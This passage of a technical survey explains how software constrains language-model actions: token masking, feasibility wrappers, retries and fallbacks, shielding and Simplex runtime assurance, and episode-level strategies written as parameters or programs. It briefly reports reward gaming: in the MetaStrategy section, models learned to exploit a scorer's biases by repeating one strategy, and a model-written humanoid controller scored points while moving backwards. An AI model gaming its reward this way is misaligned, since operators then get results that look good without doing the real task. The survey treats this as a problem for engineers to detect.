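Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a model in practice to be restricted to legal calls, in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. A web API lets one program request a service from another, and its specification lists the permitted addresses, methods and arguments. Their software translated these specifications into masks automatically. The main test had 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack, such as saving a project as a template. The models either wrote the complete call or were given the correct address and method and filled in the arguments.

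The table shows averages for the open models. The unmasked averages leave out models that produced no runnable code at all.

| Result | Complete call, no mask | Complete call, mask | Arguments only, no mask | Arguments only, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 13% | 28% | 26% | 57% |
| Address or argument not in the specification | 31% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| Runnable | 92% | 81% | 98% | 85% |

Masking removed every illegal address and argument and about doubled the share of correct calls. But with the mask on, 43% of calls were still wrong even when the model received the right address. A legal argument can have the wrong value or be one the task didn't ask for. The share of runnable calls also fell, possibly because of the distortion described above.

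On a smaller set of 28 tasks from real projects, masking lowered the share of correct complete calls for 6 of 23 models. The unoptimised software also cut generation speed by about two thirds to three quarters, compared with 8% in Dang and colleagues' test.

The open models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models may gain less, since *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a well-fitted mask helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion.

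### A schema that changes with the state

A schema that limits power to between −25 and 25 kW blocks an order to charge at 40 kW, but not an order to charge at 25 kW when the battery is full, because a fixed schema contains no information about the battery's current charge level.

The software can close much of this gap by rebuilding the schema before every call. It reads the charge from the meter, calculates the feasible range of actions and puts that range in the schema. At 98 kWh the battery has room for 2 kWh, or 8 kW for a quarter hour, so the range becomes −25 to 8 kW. When the battery is full, the range is −25 to 0 kW.

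Any power setting the model then completes is feasible for the charge the meter showed. The charge may change while the model is writing, so a feasibility wrapper still needs to check the action just before it takes effect. The model can also choose badly within the allowed range, as the small models did in Lucca's strategy game.

The same technique can cover a full plan of 96 settings. Each setting determines the battery's next charge level, so the checker can update the allowed range as the model writes. This works only as long as the real battery's charge matches the calculated charge.

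Masking from the current state can still distort the model's choices over a whole run. In *Stateful CARS*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) built a small customer-service task in which an agent may issue a refund only after authenticating the customer, reading the record and confirming ownership. Their strongest mask used everything the agent had observed and blocked every action that was inadmissible or certain to lead to failure. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distribution of the resulting runs was 0.742 away from the model's own distribution over valid runs. When small Qwen models supplied the probabilities, the distance was between 0.36 and 0.97 in the eight cases where valid runs were rarest.

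Plain rejection sampling removed the distortion but needed 1,557 model calls per valid run. Shihab and colleagues' exact method needed far fewer sampling steps, but it has to work through the possible histories, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Three choices at each of 96 steps give about 6 × 10^45 possible histories.

The battery in the worked example can't reach a dead end, because doing nothing is always feasible. It could if the operator required it to end the day with 50 kWh. An empty battery needs eight full steps to reach that level, so a mask that looks ahead would force it to charge from 22:00, whatever the price. The mask would enforce the rule, but it wouldn't make the model plan for it in the afternoon, when power may have been cheaper.

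## How does a feasibility wrapper work, and what can it not fix?

A feasibility wrapper checks each action just before it takes effect. Unlike masking, it doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so it also works with models whose APIs don't expose them.

### Four designs

Every wrapper needs a function that computes F(s), the set of feasible actions in the current state. Designs differ in how they use F(s).

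The wrapper can compute the set beforehand and offer the model nothing else, as Lucca did with a numbered list of legal moves:

```
options = feasible(read_state())
action = ask_model(options)
```

This works well when the options are few enough to list. For a power setting, the wrapper would offer a range.

Alternatively, the model answers freely, and the wrapper rejects an infeasible answer and asks again:

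```
repeat up to 3 times:
    action = ask_model(reason)
    if action is in feasible(read_state()):
        return action
    reason = explain_rejection(action)
return fallback_action
```

An unlucky step can take many more attempts than the average. For independent attempts, a share p of which are feasible, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation*, give the number needed to obtain a feasible answer with probability 1 − δ:

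N = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)), rounded up.

A 99.9% chance of getting at least one feasible answer takes 4 attempts when 85% of answers are feasible, and 43 when only 15% are, which was GPT-4o's rate in a delivery-routing test.

A wrapper can also correct the action without another call:

```
action = ask_model()
return the a' in feasible(read_state()) closest to action
```

Given a proposed action a in state s, the wrapper picks the action a' in the feasible set F(s) that minimises the distance |a − a'|. A feasible action stays unchanged, because its distance from itself is zero. When F(s) is a range, the wrapper moves an action beyond either end to that end, which engineers call clamping.

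Suppose the battery holds 96.25 kWh, its limit is 100 kWh, and the model outputs a charging rate of 25 kW. Over a quarter hour, that rate would add 6.25 kWh, but the battery has room for only 3.75 kWh. The wrapper therefore cuts the rate to 3.75 / 0.25 = 15 kW.

Replacing an infeasible action with the nearest feasible one makes sense only if nearby actions have similar effects. That holds for power settings but not for chess moves, where moving a piece one square further can lose the game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) suggests a version that doesn't need to measure the distance between actions. The agent ranks several actions, and the software takes the highest-ranked one that passes its check.

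Finally, the wrapper can switch to a preset fallback action:

```
action = ask_model(time_limit = 60 seconds)
if action is missing or not in feasible(read_state()):
    action = do_nothing
```

The fallback is the only one of the four designs that covers a model that doesn't answer at all, so the other three usually need it as a last resort. It must itself be feasible in every state. Doing nothing is always feasible for the battery, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes planes that fall back to circling in a safe place and ground vehicles that brake to a halt.

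### Feasible now, stuck later

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no action can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only those states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules forever. If the car is a distance d from the wall and can brake at a maximum rate b, it is in the safe set as long as its speed is at most √(2bd).

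The battery has the same problem under the earlier rule that it must end the day with 50 kWh. With k steps left, it needs a charge of at least 50 − 6.25k kWh to reach that target. At 23:00 there are four steps left, so it needs 25 kWh. Suppose it holds exactly 25 kWh and the model proposes selling 6.25 kWh because the price has jumped. The sale is within the power limit and the available charge, so a wrapper that checks only the current step allows it. The battery then holds 18.75 kWh and can reach at most 37.5 kWh by midnight.

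To prevent this, the wrapper has to look ahead. Two established methods that do so are shielding, which comes from reinforcement learning, and the Simplex design, which comes from control engineering.

### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield before the run starts. The designers write down the safety rules and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The software then treats the task as a game against an environment that always picks the worst response the model allows:

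1. It removes every state that breaks a rule.
2. It removes every state from which the environment can force the system into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
3. In the states that remain, it permits only actions that lead to another remaining state, whatever the environment does.

Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank can gain 6 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill it completely. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Even this small example produced a game with 602 states.

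Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system never breaks a rule and that the shield blocks an action only if the model allows it to lead to a violation. Both results depend on the simplified model. If the environment does something the model rules out, their construction counts that as a win for the shield, and the guarantee no longer applies. For example, if the valve could really let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could cause an overflow.

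### The Simplex design

Simplex keeps a second, simpler controller ready to take over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which need not be verified, normally chooses the actions. A verified baseline controller can keep the system safe starting from any state in a known set of recoverable states. A decision module checks each proposed action and switches control to the baseline controller before the system can leave that set.

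For the battery, the baseline could be "charge at full power until the battery holds 50 kWh". At 23:00, the decision module calculates that the baseline could no longer succeed after the proposed sale, so it switches to the baseline and the battery starts charging. The language model does not need to be reliable, provided that the switch works.

The same idea can protect a human controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

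Designers must also decide when to switch back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module predicts the state one step ahead and switches to the baseline if that state is outside the safe region. It then keeps the baseline running long enough to stabilise the system, because rapid switching can itself cause instability.

Verifying a baseline in advance can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during the run can replace that verification. In its simulations, groups of F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such systems check whole sequences of commands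 and fall back on a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

### What the guarantees assume

| Design | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, rejecting or correcting actions | The next action is feasible | The rules behind F(s) are right and the state reading is current |
| Shielding | The system never breaks a stated rule | The simplified model covers everything the environment can do, and the run starts in a safe state |
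| Simplex | The system never leaves the recoverable states | The model of the system's behaviour is accurate, the run starts in a recoverable state, and the baseline and decision module work in every cycle |

The last condition is easy to overlook. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the operating system crashes and the decision module stops as a result, nothing protects the equipment.

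Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Designers can allow for a range of possible behaviours, but a more cautious model also forbids more actions that would have been safe. The guarantees also cover only the rules that someone wrote down, so they don't by themselves show that a controller is safe.

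### Repairing a whole solution

FALCON, a system by Liu and colleagues, applies the same correction to complete plans for seven hard optimisation problems, including delivery routing and factory scheduling. A grammar makes the model's output readable, and problem-specific code then repairs whatever breaks the rules. For delivery routes, the code deletes repeated stops, inserts missing ones and splits any route that overloads a vehicle.

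Liu and colleagues require three things of this repair code. It must turn every readable input into a feasible solution, leave feasible solutions alone, and change a solution by no more than α × v, where v measures how badly the solution breaks the rules and α is a constant. The first requirement gives 100% feasibility by definition. The third limits the damage to quality. If f is the cost to be minimised, and it rises by at most L for each unit of change, then

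cost after repair ≤ f(x) + L × α × v(x).

The bound compares the repaired solution only with the model's own solution, so a poor plan that breaks no rules stays poor.

In the tests, every FALCON solution was feasible on all seven problems. Without the repair code, the share fell to 94% for finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities and to 85% for delivery routing. The code had to repair about 3% of solutions on the simplest problems and up to 18.5% on the more complex ones. Repair lowered solution quality only slightly. With it, delivery routes were on average 3.52% worse than the reference solutions, compared with 3.41% without it.

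A feasibility wrapper can quickly repair a proposed route because any list of cities is easy to turn into a valid round trip. For a tight school timetable, finding any arrangement without clashes can be as hard as the original problem, so there may be no quick repair.

### Checkers that the model writes itself

Writing the function that computes F(s) takes work for a game like chess, because the rules are long. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write it. The Google DeepMind team started from a chess contest in which illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses.

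For each game, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two Python functions. One proposes a move, and the other judges whether a given move is legal. The software improved them in a loop:

1. It ran the code in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping when the code crashed or made an illegal move.
2. It gave the model up to five of the failed steps with their error messages.
3. The model rewrote the code. If the checker had approved an illegal move, the model revised both functions. If the checker had correctly rejected the move, it revised only the proposing function.
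4. The software kept several versions and chose which to improve next, balancing those that already worked well against less explored ones.

The loop ended when every move was legal or time ran out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess took 64. Lou and colleagues removed the lists of available moves that some games print, so the code couldn't copy them.

They did this for 145 one- and two-player games, leaving out nine games of free conversation. In new test runs, all of the code's moves were legal. They then let Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the moves, and the checker rejected illegal ones and prompted the model again. In 16 two-player games, Flash won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. The table shows the average reward in 16 one-player games, on a scale from 0 to 1.

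| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2-High | 0.844 |
| Policy written wholly in code | 0.870 |

For the last row, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program that played the entire game without calling a model. This took more rounds, 89.4 on average, because the loop now rewarded good play as well as legal moves. Running the finished program cost almost nothing, while the tests of the two GPT-5.2 versions cost about $640.

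The program's narrow average lead over GPT-5.2-High depends on one peg-jumping puzzle, in which the program scored 1.0 and GPT-5.2-High 0.429. Without that puzzle, GPT-5.2-High would lead by 0.872 to 0.861. The puzzle was also the only game in which GPT-5.2-High often made illegal moves, about 22% of the time, so a checker might have closed the gap. Across all the games, GPT-5.2-High did better in five, the program did better in three, and they tied in eight. Lou and colleagues played each game only five times with GPT-5.2-High, and they didn't write code policies for two-player games, which usually require searching through an opponent's possible replies. The best models of late 2026 are also stronger than GPT-5.2-High.

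### How much wrappers help stronger models

A wrapper can do more than check single actions. The one in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) also explains the tools' rules before the run, adds advice drawn from earlier runs, and checks for loops. GPT-5.5 wrote and revised it over six rounds, using the failed training runs of Qwen3-4B, a small model. Xu and colleagues then froze the wrapper and tested it on new tasks.

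With the wrapper, Qwen3-4B's average success rate rose from 27.9% to 59.5% on four environments from the AgentBench suite, and from 36.3% to 71.0% on three customer-service tests. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 2.8, 4.4 and 3.4 percentage points on average across all seven. One likely reason is that stronger models make fewer of the errors that a wrapper can catch.

Which part mattered depended on the task. In airline customer service, the action checks block a booking if, for example, the payments don't add up to the price. Removing these checks lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate by a relative 61.7%. In the simulated household ALFWorld, removing them lowered it by only 1.0%, but removing the loop monitor lowered it by 86.5%, from 88.1% to about 12%. An agent that keeps opening and closing the same drawer never does anything infeasible, so only a check on the whole run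 can catch it.

Frontier models still need checks when they control robots. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. The model proposes several ranked positions for the robot's gripper. The wrapper tests whether the arm's joints can reach each one (a kinematic check) and moves the gripper to the highest-ranked position that passes. If none passes, the wrapper returns the reasons for each failure and the model tries again.

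GPT-6 Astra did ten tasks once under this strict check and once under a lenient one, which lets the arm move approximately to a position it can't reach exactly.

| Check | Tasks completed | Decisions per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 32.5 |
| Lenient | 10 of 10 | 46.9 | 48.3 |

One extra success in ten single runs could be chance, but the difference in the number of decisions is much larger. The model needed almost three times as many with the lenient check, because it had to observe where the arm had ended up and correct the remaining error itself.

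A wrapper that changes an action should therefore report the change to the model. When Huang and colleagues kept the strict check but removed the reports comparing the requested movement with the actual one, decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the model completed eight tasks instead of nine.

### Feasible and still bad

A feasibility wrapper does not make a model choose well. In a sliding-tile puzzle, one of the one-player games, GPT-5.2-High made only legal moves but earned a reward of just 0.183. On RoboColiseum, all four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept trying and failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. The arm could reach those positions, but the grasps didn't hold. Across the tasks that test general object handling, the models scored 0.39 to 0.47, while the specialised robot policies listed beside them scored 0.63 to 0.66.

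Correction can make a confused answer look sensible. Suppose the battery is almost full, but the model misreads its charge as 20 kWh and requests 25 kW. The wrapper reduces the power, which protects the battery, but no one will notice the misreading unless they check the log. A unit error may not trigger the wrapper. If the model writes 6.25, meaning the energy in kWh, the wrapper treats it as 6.25 kW, which is feasible, and the battery charges at a quarter of the intended rate.

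### A wrong rulebook

A wrapper enforces its rules whether or not they are accurate. If the battery has aged and holds only 90 kWh, a wrapper that still assumes 100 kWh will approve a full step of charging at 88 kWh. The opposite error is harder to notice, because a wrapper that wrongly forbids charging above 80 kWh lowers profits without causing an accident or an error message.

The first problem may appear in the AutoHarness results. The 100% figure comes from runs in which the code proposed the moves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose moves and the checker judged them, between 96.6% and 100% were legal, depending on the one-player game. The model probably tried moves that the code would never have proposed, and the checker wrongly approved some of them.

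The share of legal moves also can't reveal a checker that is too strict. A chess checker that never allowed castling could still score 100%. The code can also contain hidden assumptions. The Minesweeper program assumes that the board has ten hidden mines, so on a board with a different number it would misjudge the risk that a guess hits one.

### Retries without end

Asking the model again works only if its next answer is likely to differ. Models tend to repeat errors that are already in their context, so the attempts aren't independent and the formula for N is too optimistic.

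Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, studied such a loop for planning recovery from a cyberattack. The model proposes several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions differ too much, the system takes none of the actions, gathers feedback (for instance, by trying an action on a copy of the network) and asks the model again.

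Hammar and colleagues prove that an operator can set the threshold so that a useless action gets through with at most a chosen probability. But a system that refuses every action also meets this condition. If the operator sets the threshold from 99 examples, any chosen probability below 1% makes the system refuse every time. They acknowledge that the result doesn't guarantee that the loop ever produces an action. To prove that it does, they also assume that the model learns from feedback as an ideal statistician would.

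A practical wrapper therefore needs a limit on retries. In their comparisons, Huang and colleagues ended a run after 30 rejections, but a time limit often matters more. If each call takes 8 seconds, there is time for 112 attempts in the battery's quarter hour, but not for even one on a robot that acts ten times a second.

### Fallbacks that hide a weak model

Once the limit is reached, the fallback takes over, and the results partly measure the fallback. Suppose the battery's fallback is the threshold rule from the first section, which buys at €0.08 and sells at €0.20. If the model never gives a usable answer, the battery still trades all day and makes a reasonable profit. An operator who looks only at the profit would conclude that the model trades well.

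In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) avoid this when they test language models on tasks with hidden information. Their software logs every prompt, the full answer, whether the parser could read it, and any fallback that replaced it. They count failed steps in the score instead of repeating them until the model answers properly, so the score reflects what an operator would get. Huang and colleagues likewise record the proposed action, the command the robot received and the movement that followed as three separate entries.

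The battery's operator should log how many of the 96 daily actions came from the model unchanged, how many the wrapper corrected, and how many were fallbacks. The operator should also run the fallback rule alone on the same prices. If the rule earns as much as the model and wrapper together, the model calls aren't adding anything.

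## What does an episode-level strategy look like, and how is it made and run?

The threshold rule used as a fallback under per-step control can also run the battery all day, with the model choosing the rule's numbers beforehand. The operator then has hours to check them, instead of the seconds or minutes available within a step.

### From task description to revision

For the battery, one round of the procedure could go as follows:

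1. The designers describe the task and the allowed fields. The prompt gives the battery's limits, tomorrow's weather forecast and the aim of making a profit. It asks for a buying price from €0 to €60 per MWh, a selling price from €70 to €1,000 per MWh, and a reserve from 0 to 100 kWh, all in whole numbers.
2. The model generates several candidate strategies.
3. Code validates each candidate's fields, types and ranges.
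4. The executor runs the valid candidates in a simulation with recorded prices from, say, the last 60 days. It also runs the current strategy on the same days.
5. The operator approves one candidate, or sets a rule that does so. The rule might require a higher average profit than the current strategy's and no day with a loss above €2.
6. The executor applies the approved strategy at every step of the next day.
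7. The software records the prices, the actions, any corrections by the feasibility wrapper, and the profit.
8. After the episode, the model receives this record and proposes a revision, which must pass the same checks.

If no candidate passes, the battery keeps its current strategy, so a useless answer from the model only means missing a possible improvement. Recorded prices are a fair test for a battery this small because its trades hardly affect the market. A very large battery would change the prices it trades at, and the simulation would have to include that effect.

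### Six steps without a model call

Suppose the approved strategy is to buy below €40 per MWh (€0.04 per kWh), sell above €90 and keep 20 kWh in reserve. The battery starts at 90 kWh.

| Price per MWh | Executor's decision | Energy moved | Charge afterwards | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | Buy | +6.25 kWh | 96.25 kWh | −€0.19 |
| €35 | Buy | +3.75 kWh | 100 kWh | −€0.13 |
| €60 | Hold | 0 | 100 kWh | €0 |
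| €95 | Sell | −6.25 kWh | 93.75 kWh | +€0.59 |
| €110 | Sell | −6.25 kWh | 87.5 kWh | +€0.69 |
| €100 | Sell | −6.25 kWh | 81.25 kWh | +€0.63 |

Over 90 minutes, the battery brings in €1.59 and ends with 8.75 kWh less than it started with. At the €35 price, the wrapper limits the purchase to the room left in the battery.

### Parameter sets

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, uses a much larger set of parameters to arrange the products, videos and advertisements on its homepage. In *MetaStrategy*, the model fills in five groups of settings but never picks the items itself. Most settings are whole numbers from −2 to 2. They include how much weight to give clicks compared with sales, and whether to show more live video.

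Code reads the model's JSON answer, checks it against the schema, translates it into the ranking system's own parameters, and attaches those to a single list-building program that can't affect the others. About ten existing programs build competing lists from the same items, and a scoring program picks the list that the user sees. A poor strategy will therefore usually produce a list that loses to one from an existing program.

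The model runs in the background and writes a new strategy only when a user's situation has changed enough. The homepage uses the latest valid strategy, or a default if there is none, so the user never waits for the model.

The deployed model has only 0.8 billion parameters and needed training for this task. After training, it wrote a valid strategy for 98% of test requests, compared with 4% for an untrained model of the same size. In a week-long trial in July 2026 with millions of users, its lists won 28% of the comparisons. Clicks rose by 2.1% and the value of purchases by 2.8%, while the number of purchases didn't change significantly.

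During training, the engineers replayed logged requests through the real ranking system without showing the results to users. The scoring program supplied the reward, and some models learned to exploit its biases. One model with 4 billion parameters gave the same combination of four weights, out of 625 possible combinations, in 77% of its valid answers. The engineers then added the most common strategies as competitors, so repeating them no longer won, and the share fell to 41%. Any test that a model can practise against carries this risk, including 60 days of recorded battery prices.

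A parameter set can also determine which planning method the executor uses. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a local grid whose operator asks 40 households to use less power when demand is too high. Llama 3.3 70B chooses the planning method, the households to ask, the size of the request and the theme of the message. Code moves out-of-range numbers to the nearest limit and rejects contradictory settings, such as a search with fewer than two options.

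The model also writes the message and estimates its effect on a sample of 40% of the households asked. That estimate can raise or lower a household's probability of complying by at most 0.30. Ordinary code calculates everything else, including the schedule, the households' behaviour and the power flow.

The table shows the average penalty over five simulated days. The penalty combines demand above the limit, low voltage and the power that households gave up, so lower is better.

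| Planning method | Who set the other fields | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Try several full schedules and keep the cheapest | Researchers | 1,277 |
| Revise the schedule after each step | Researchers | 1,550 |
| Fix one schedule in advance | Researchers | 1,571 |
| Divide the reduction among areas | Researchers | 2,388 |
| Revise after each step (the model's choice every time) | Model | 2,012 |

Missing the best method explains only part of the model's result. The method it chose scored 1,550 with the researchers' settings, so the model's choices in the other fields, all of them valid, added 462 points. The comparison favours the search, because the search tests its schedules with the same power-flow model that calculates the penalty.

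The study also shows why the record should cover results as well as actions. De Curtò and de Zarzà deliberately changed the code to request smaller reductions from less useful households. A check that the executor was using the declared planning method still passed every time, but the total voltage shortfall grew to 2.7 times its normal size.

### Directives to a fast planner

A strategy can also be a few words of instruction to a planner that works out the details. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning*, built such a system for a simulated car:

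1. A small vision model in the car turns the camera image into a list of objects with their distances and directions.
2. A language model in the cloud, DeepSeek-V3, reads the list and writes a sequence of directives, such as "right, keep, left", and a driving style that sets the speed.
3. A standard route-finding method called A* looks for the cheapest path across a grid. Besides the usual costs, each move gets a discount if it carries out the current directive, a small charge if it delays or repeats it, and a large charge if it contradicts it.
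4. A controller follows the path and updates the steering and speed ten times a second. It uses model predictive control, which means that it keeps simulating the next few seconds and choosing the best inputs.

The language model takes 4.13 seconds on average. At the test speed of 4.2 metres per second, the car travels 17 metres in that time and the controller acts about 41 times. Because the directives only change the cost of a path, the planner can delay a turn that an obstacle blocks, but it must complete the whole sequence before reaching the goal.

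The model can also adjust the size of the penalties. In one example, the planned path turned too early. The model lowered the penalty for delay from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, after which the turns lined up with the obstacles.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on three versions of a road with seven obstacles. It finished about 12% sooner than the controller alone, and its largest sideways deviation was about 45% smaller. Compared with ordinary A* paired with the same controller, it finished 11% sooner and its largest deviation was 35% smaller. These averages include only successful runs, and no failure rate is given for the new system, so the results don't show whether the directives prevent crashes.

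### Programs

In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes a short Python program for each command to a robot. For example, if the command is to move right until an apple comes into view, the program is a loop that checks the camera and moves the robot right until the object detector finds an apple.

The prompt lists the available functions and a few examples. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the software prompts the model to write it. Before running the program, the software rejects it if it imports other code, uses Python's special internal names or runs text as code. This check protects the computer but doesn't cover where the arm will go.

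On a simulated table with blocks and bowls, the programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks with new instructions and new objects. Plans written in ordinary language completed 64%, and a robot policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations completed none. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats every command as feasible and can't check whether a program is correct before running it. The system goes almost straight from generating a strategy to executing it.

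*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) added repeated trials. For six Atari games, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a program that takes the positions and velocities of the objects on the screen and returns an action. After each episode, the model received a record of the play and revised the program, for a total of 20 episodes. In one run of Pong, the program moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, and the paddle kept arriving late. The revised program moved it towards where the ball would be five time steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18.

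In 72% of all episodes, the revised program scored below the best one so far in that run, so the software kept the best program. In the median case, that program appeared by the fifth episode. No program crashed or returned an invalid action. The best program takes 11.4 microseconds to choose an action. On three of the six games, the best programs outscored a neural network trained for 20 million steps, and the network scored higher on the other three.

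For simulated walking robots, Ahmed and colleagues divided the work between the model and a numerical search. The controller has the form

action = clip(W × φ(o, t), lowest allowed, highest allowed).

The model writes φ, a list of useful quantities that the program calculates from the observation o and the time t, such as the body's angle or speed. A random search then finds the weights W by trying out different values, and "clip" keeps the result within the motors' limits. Designers could do the same for a battery, where the model might propose that the selling price depend on the hour and the charge, and a search over recorded prices could find the numbers.

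Separating the two also makes it clearer what changing the numbers can fix. In Flappy Bird, the programs survived four of eight changes to the game's physics without adjustment. Refitting only the numbers restored full survival in some of the remaining cases, but it couldn't help when gravity was reversed, because that required different logic.

### One program for every task in a domain

A program can also solve a whole class of tasks. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs Through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues had models write one program per planning domain, such as delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The program takes the starting state and goal of any task in the domain and prints a complete list of actions. Planning researchers call such a program a generalised plan.

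The model first writes pseudocode, a structured English description that resembles a program. It then follows the pseudocode by hand on six small tasks, and a validator checks the resulting plans. In one early version, the plan loaded a package onto an aeroplane while the package was still in the truck. The validator reported the unmet condition, and the model explained the mistake and added the missing step. The model writes Python code only after this stage, and the code goes through similar tests.

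With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved 82% of tasks on average across 17 domains, compared with 68% for an earlier method without these checks on the strategy. Without the pseudocode tests, GPT-4o's average fell from 60% to 49%. In 14 domains, at least one of the models' programs solved every test task. The researchers read the code of the GPT-4o and DeepSeek programs that did so and concluded that they would work for tasks of any size the domain's task generator can produce.

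A conventional planner solved more tasks, 95% within the same 45-second limit. On tasks that both solved, the best programs were faster 97% of the time, and their plans were only 1.1 times as long. Writing the programs for all 17 domains with DeepSeek cost about $5.50. The programs come with no guarantee, so an operator would still have to validate each plan. Like the battery's list of 96 settings, such a plan also can't adapt to unexpected events.

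The wording of the task description affects performance. When Stein and colleagues replaced meaningful names with labels such as "action 1", GPT-4o's average on seven domains fell from 76% to 35%. Changing a ferry to a squirrel that carries nuts between trees mostly did no harm, as the names were still meaningful. A battery schema should therefore call a field "selling price" rather than "parameter 2".

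### Scheduling rules and the simulator's log

A score shows that a strategy did badly, but not why. Li and Li (2026), in *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces*, therefore gave models the event log of a simulated factory, in which driverless vehicles carry goods between machines on three production lines. The policy is a program that assigns products to lines, ranks transport jobs, sends out vehicles and decides when they charge.

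Each version of the program runs ten times with different random events and stays fixed during each run. The software then replays the worst run and stores every event in a database. One model searches the database for bottlenecks and suggests several changes, and other models write them into the code. If the code crashes, these models have a limited number of attempts to repair it. A new version replaces the current one only if its average score is higher.

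In the best of five attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score rose from 62.5 to 78.6 out of 100. At first, according to the log, vehicles rarely charged until their batteries were empty and often drove long distances without a load. Charging earlier and favoring nearby jobs raised the score to 70.3. Later versions gave too much priority to nearly finished products, which left the first machines short of material. The models then rebalanced the priorities.

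The best conventional methods scored in the low 60s, but they couldn't control charging, so part of the gap comes from having more strategies to choose from. Without the database, the average over five attempts fell only from 77.5 to 76.2. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini dropped more, from 72.8 to 69.3. The final policy kept its lead when machines and vehicles broke down at random, even though the models hadn't revised it for breakdowns.

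### When the simulation is wrong

A test in simulation is only useful if the simulation resembles the real task. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a model wrote a program for a robot to plug in a charger and refined it over ten rounds in a simulator that the model had built from the real scene. On the real robot, the program failed in all 30 trials because the robot couldn't grasp the plug. The simulated camera measured depth accurately at close range, where the real one had blind spots.

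A program that the model refined only on the real robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. When the model could use both the robot and the simulator as it chose, its program succeeded in every trial. Each figure comes from one attempt at writing the program, so the difference between these two could be chance, but the complete failure had an identifiable cause.

The team then used the mixed approach to have a model write programs for eight tasks, some requiring two arms. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on the real robot, with no further changes and no model running. The equivalent for a new battery strategy would be to test it for a day on a small part of the capacity before it controls all of it.

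Even an accurate simulation can also reward the wrong behavior. One of Ahmed and colleagues' controllers scored 473 points while moving a simulated humanoid slightly backwards, because the task also gives points for every step the robot stays upright.

### How long one strategy lasts

Few of these systems write exactly one strategy per episode:

| System | What the model writes | When it writes a new one |
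|---|---|---|
| *MetaStrategy* | Parameter set | When a user's situation changes enough; several page requests can share one |
| de Curtò and de Zarzà | Parameter set | At decision points within a simulated day |
| Chen and colleagues | Directives | For each road situation that needs a decision |
| Liang and colleagues | Program | For each command |
| Ahmed and colleagues (Atari) | Program | After each episode, until the trials end |
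| Li and Li | Program | Between batches of simulated runs |
| *ACE-CaP-0* | Program | Once per task, for all later runs |
| Stein and colleagues | Program | Once per domain |

A strategy that lasts longer takes less writing and testing per step, but it must handle more situations that the model couldn't foresee.

### Narrow schemas and open programs

Choosing a strategy's form means trading off how much it can express against how easily people can check it. With the battery's three fields, an operator can rule out some mistakes before seeing the model's answer. The battery never buys power above €60 per MWh or sells it below €70, whatever numbers the model chooses.

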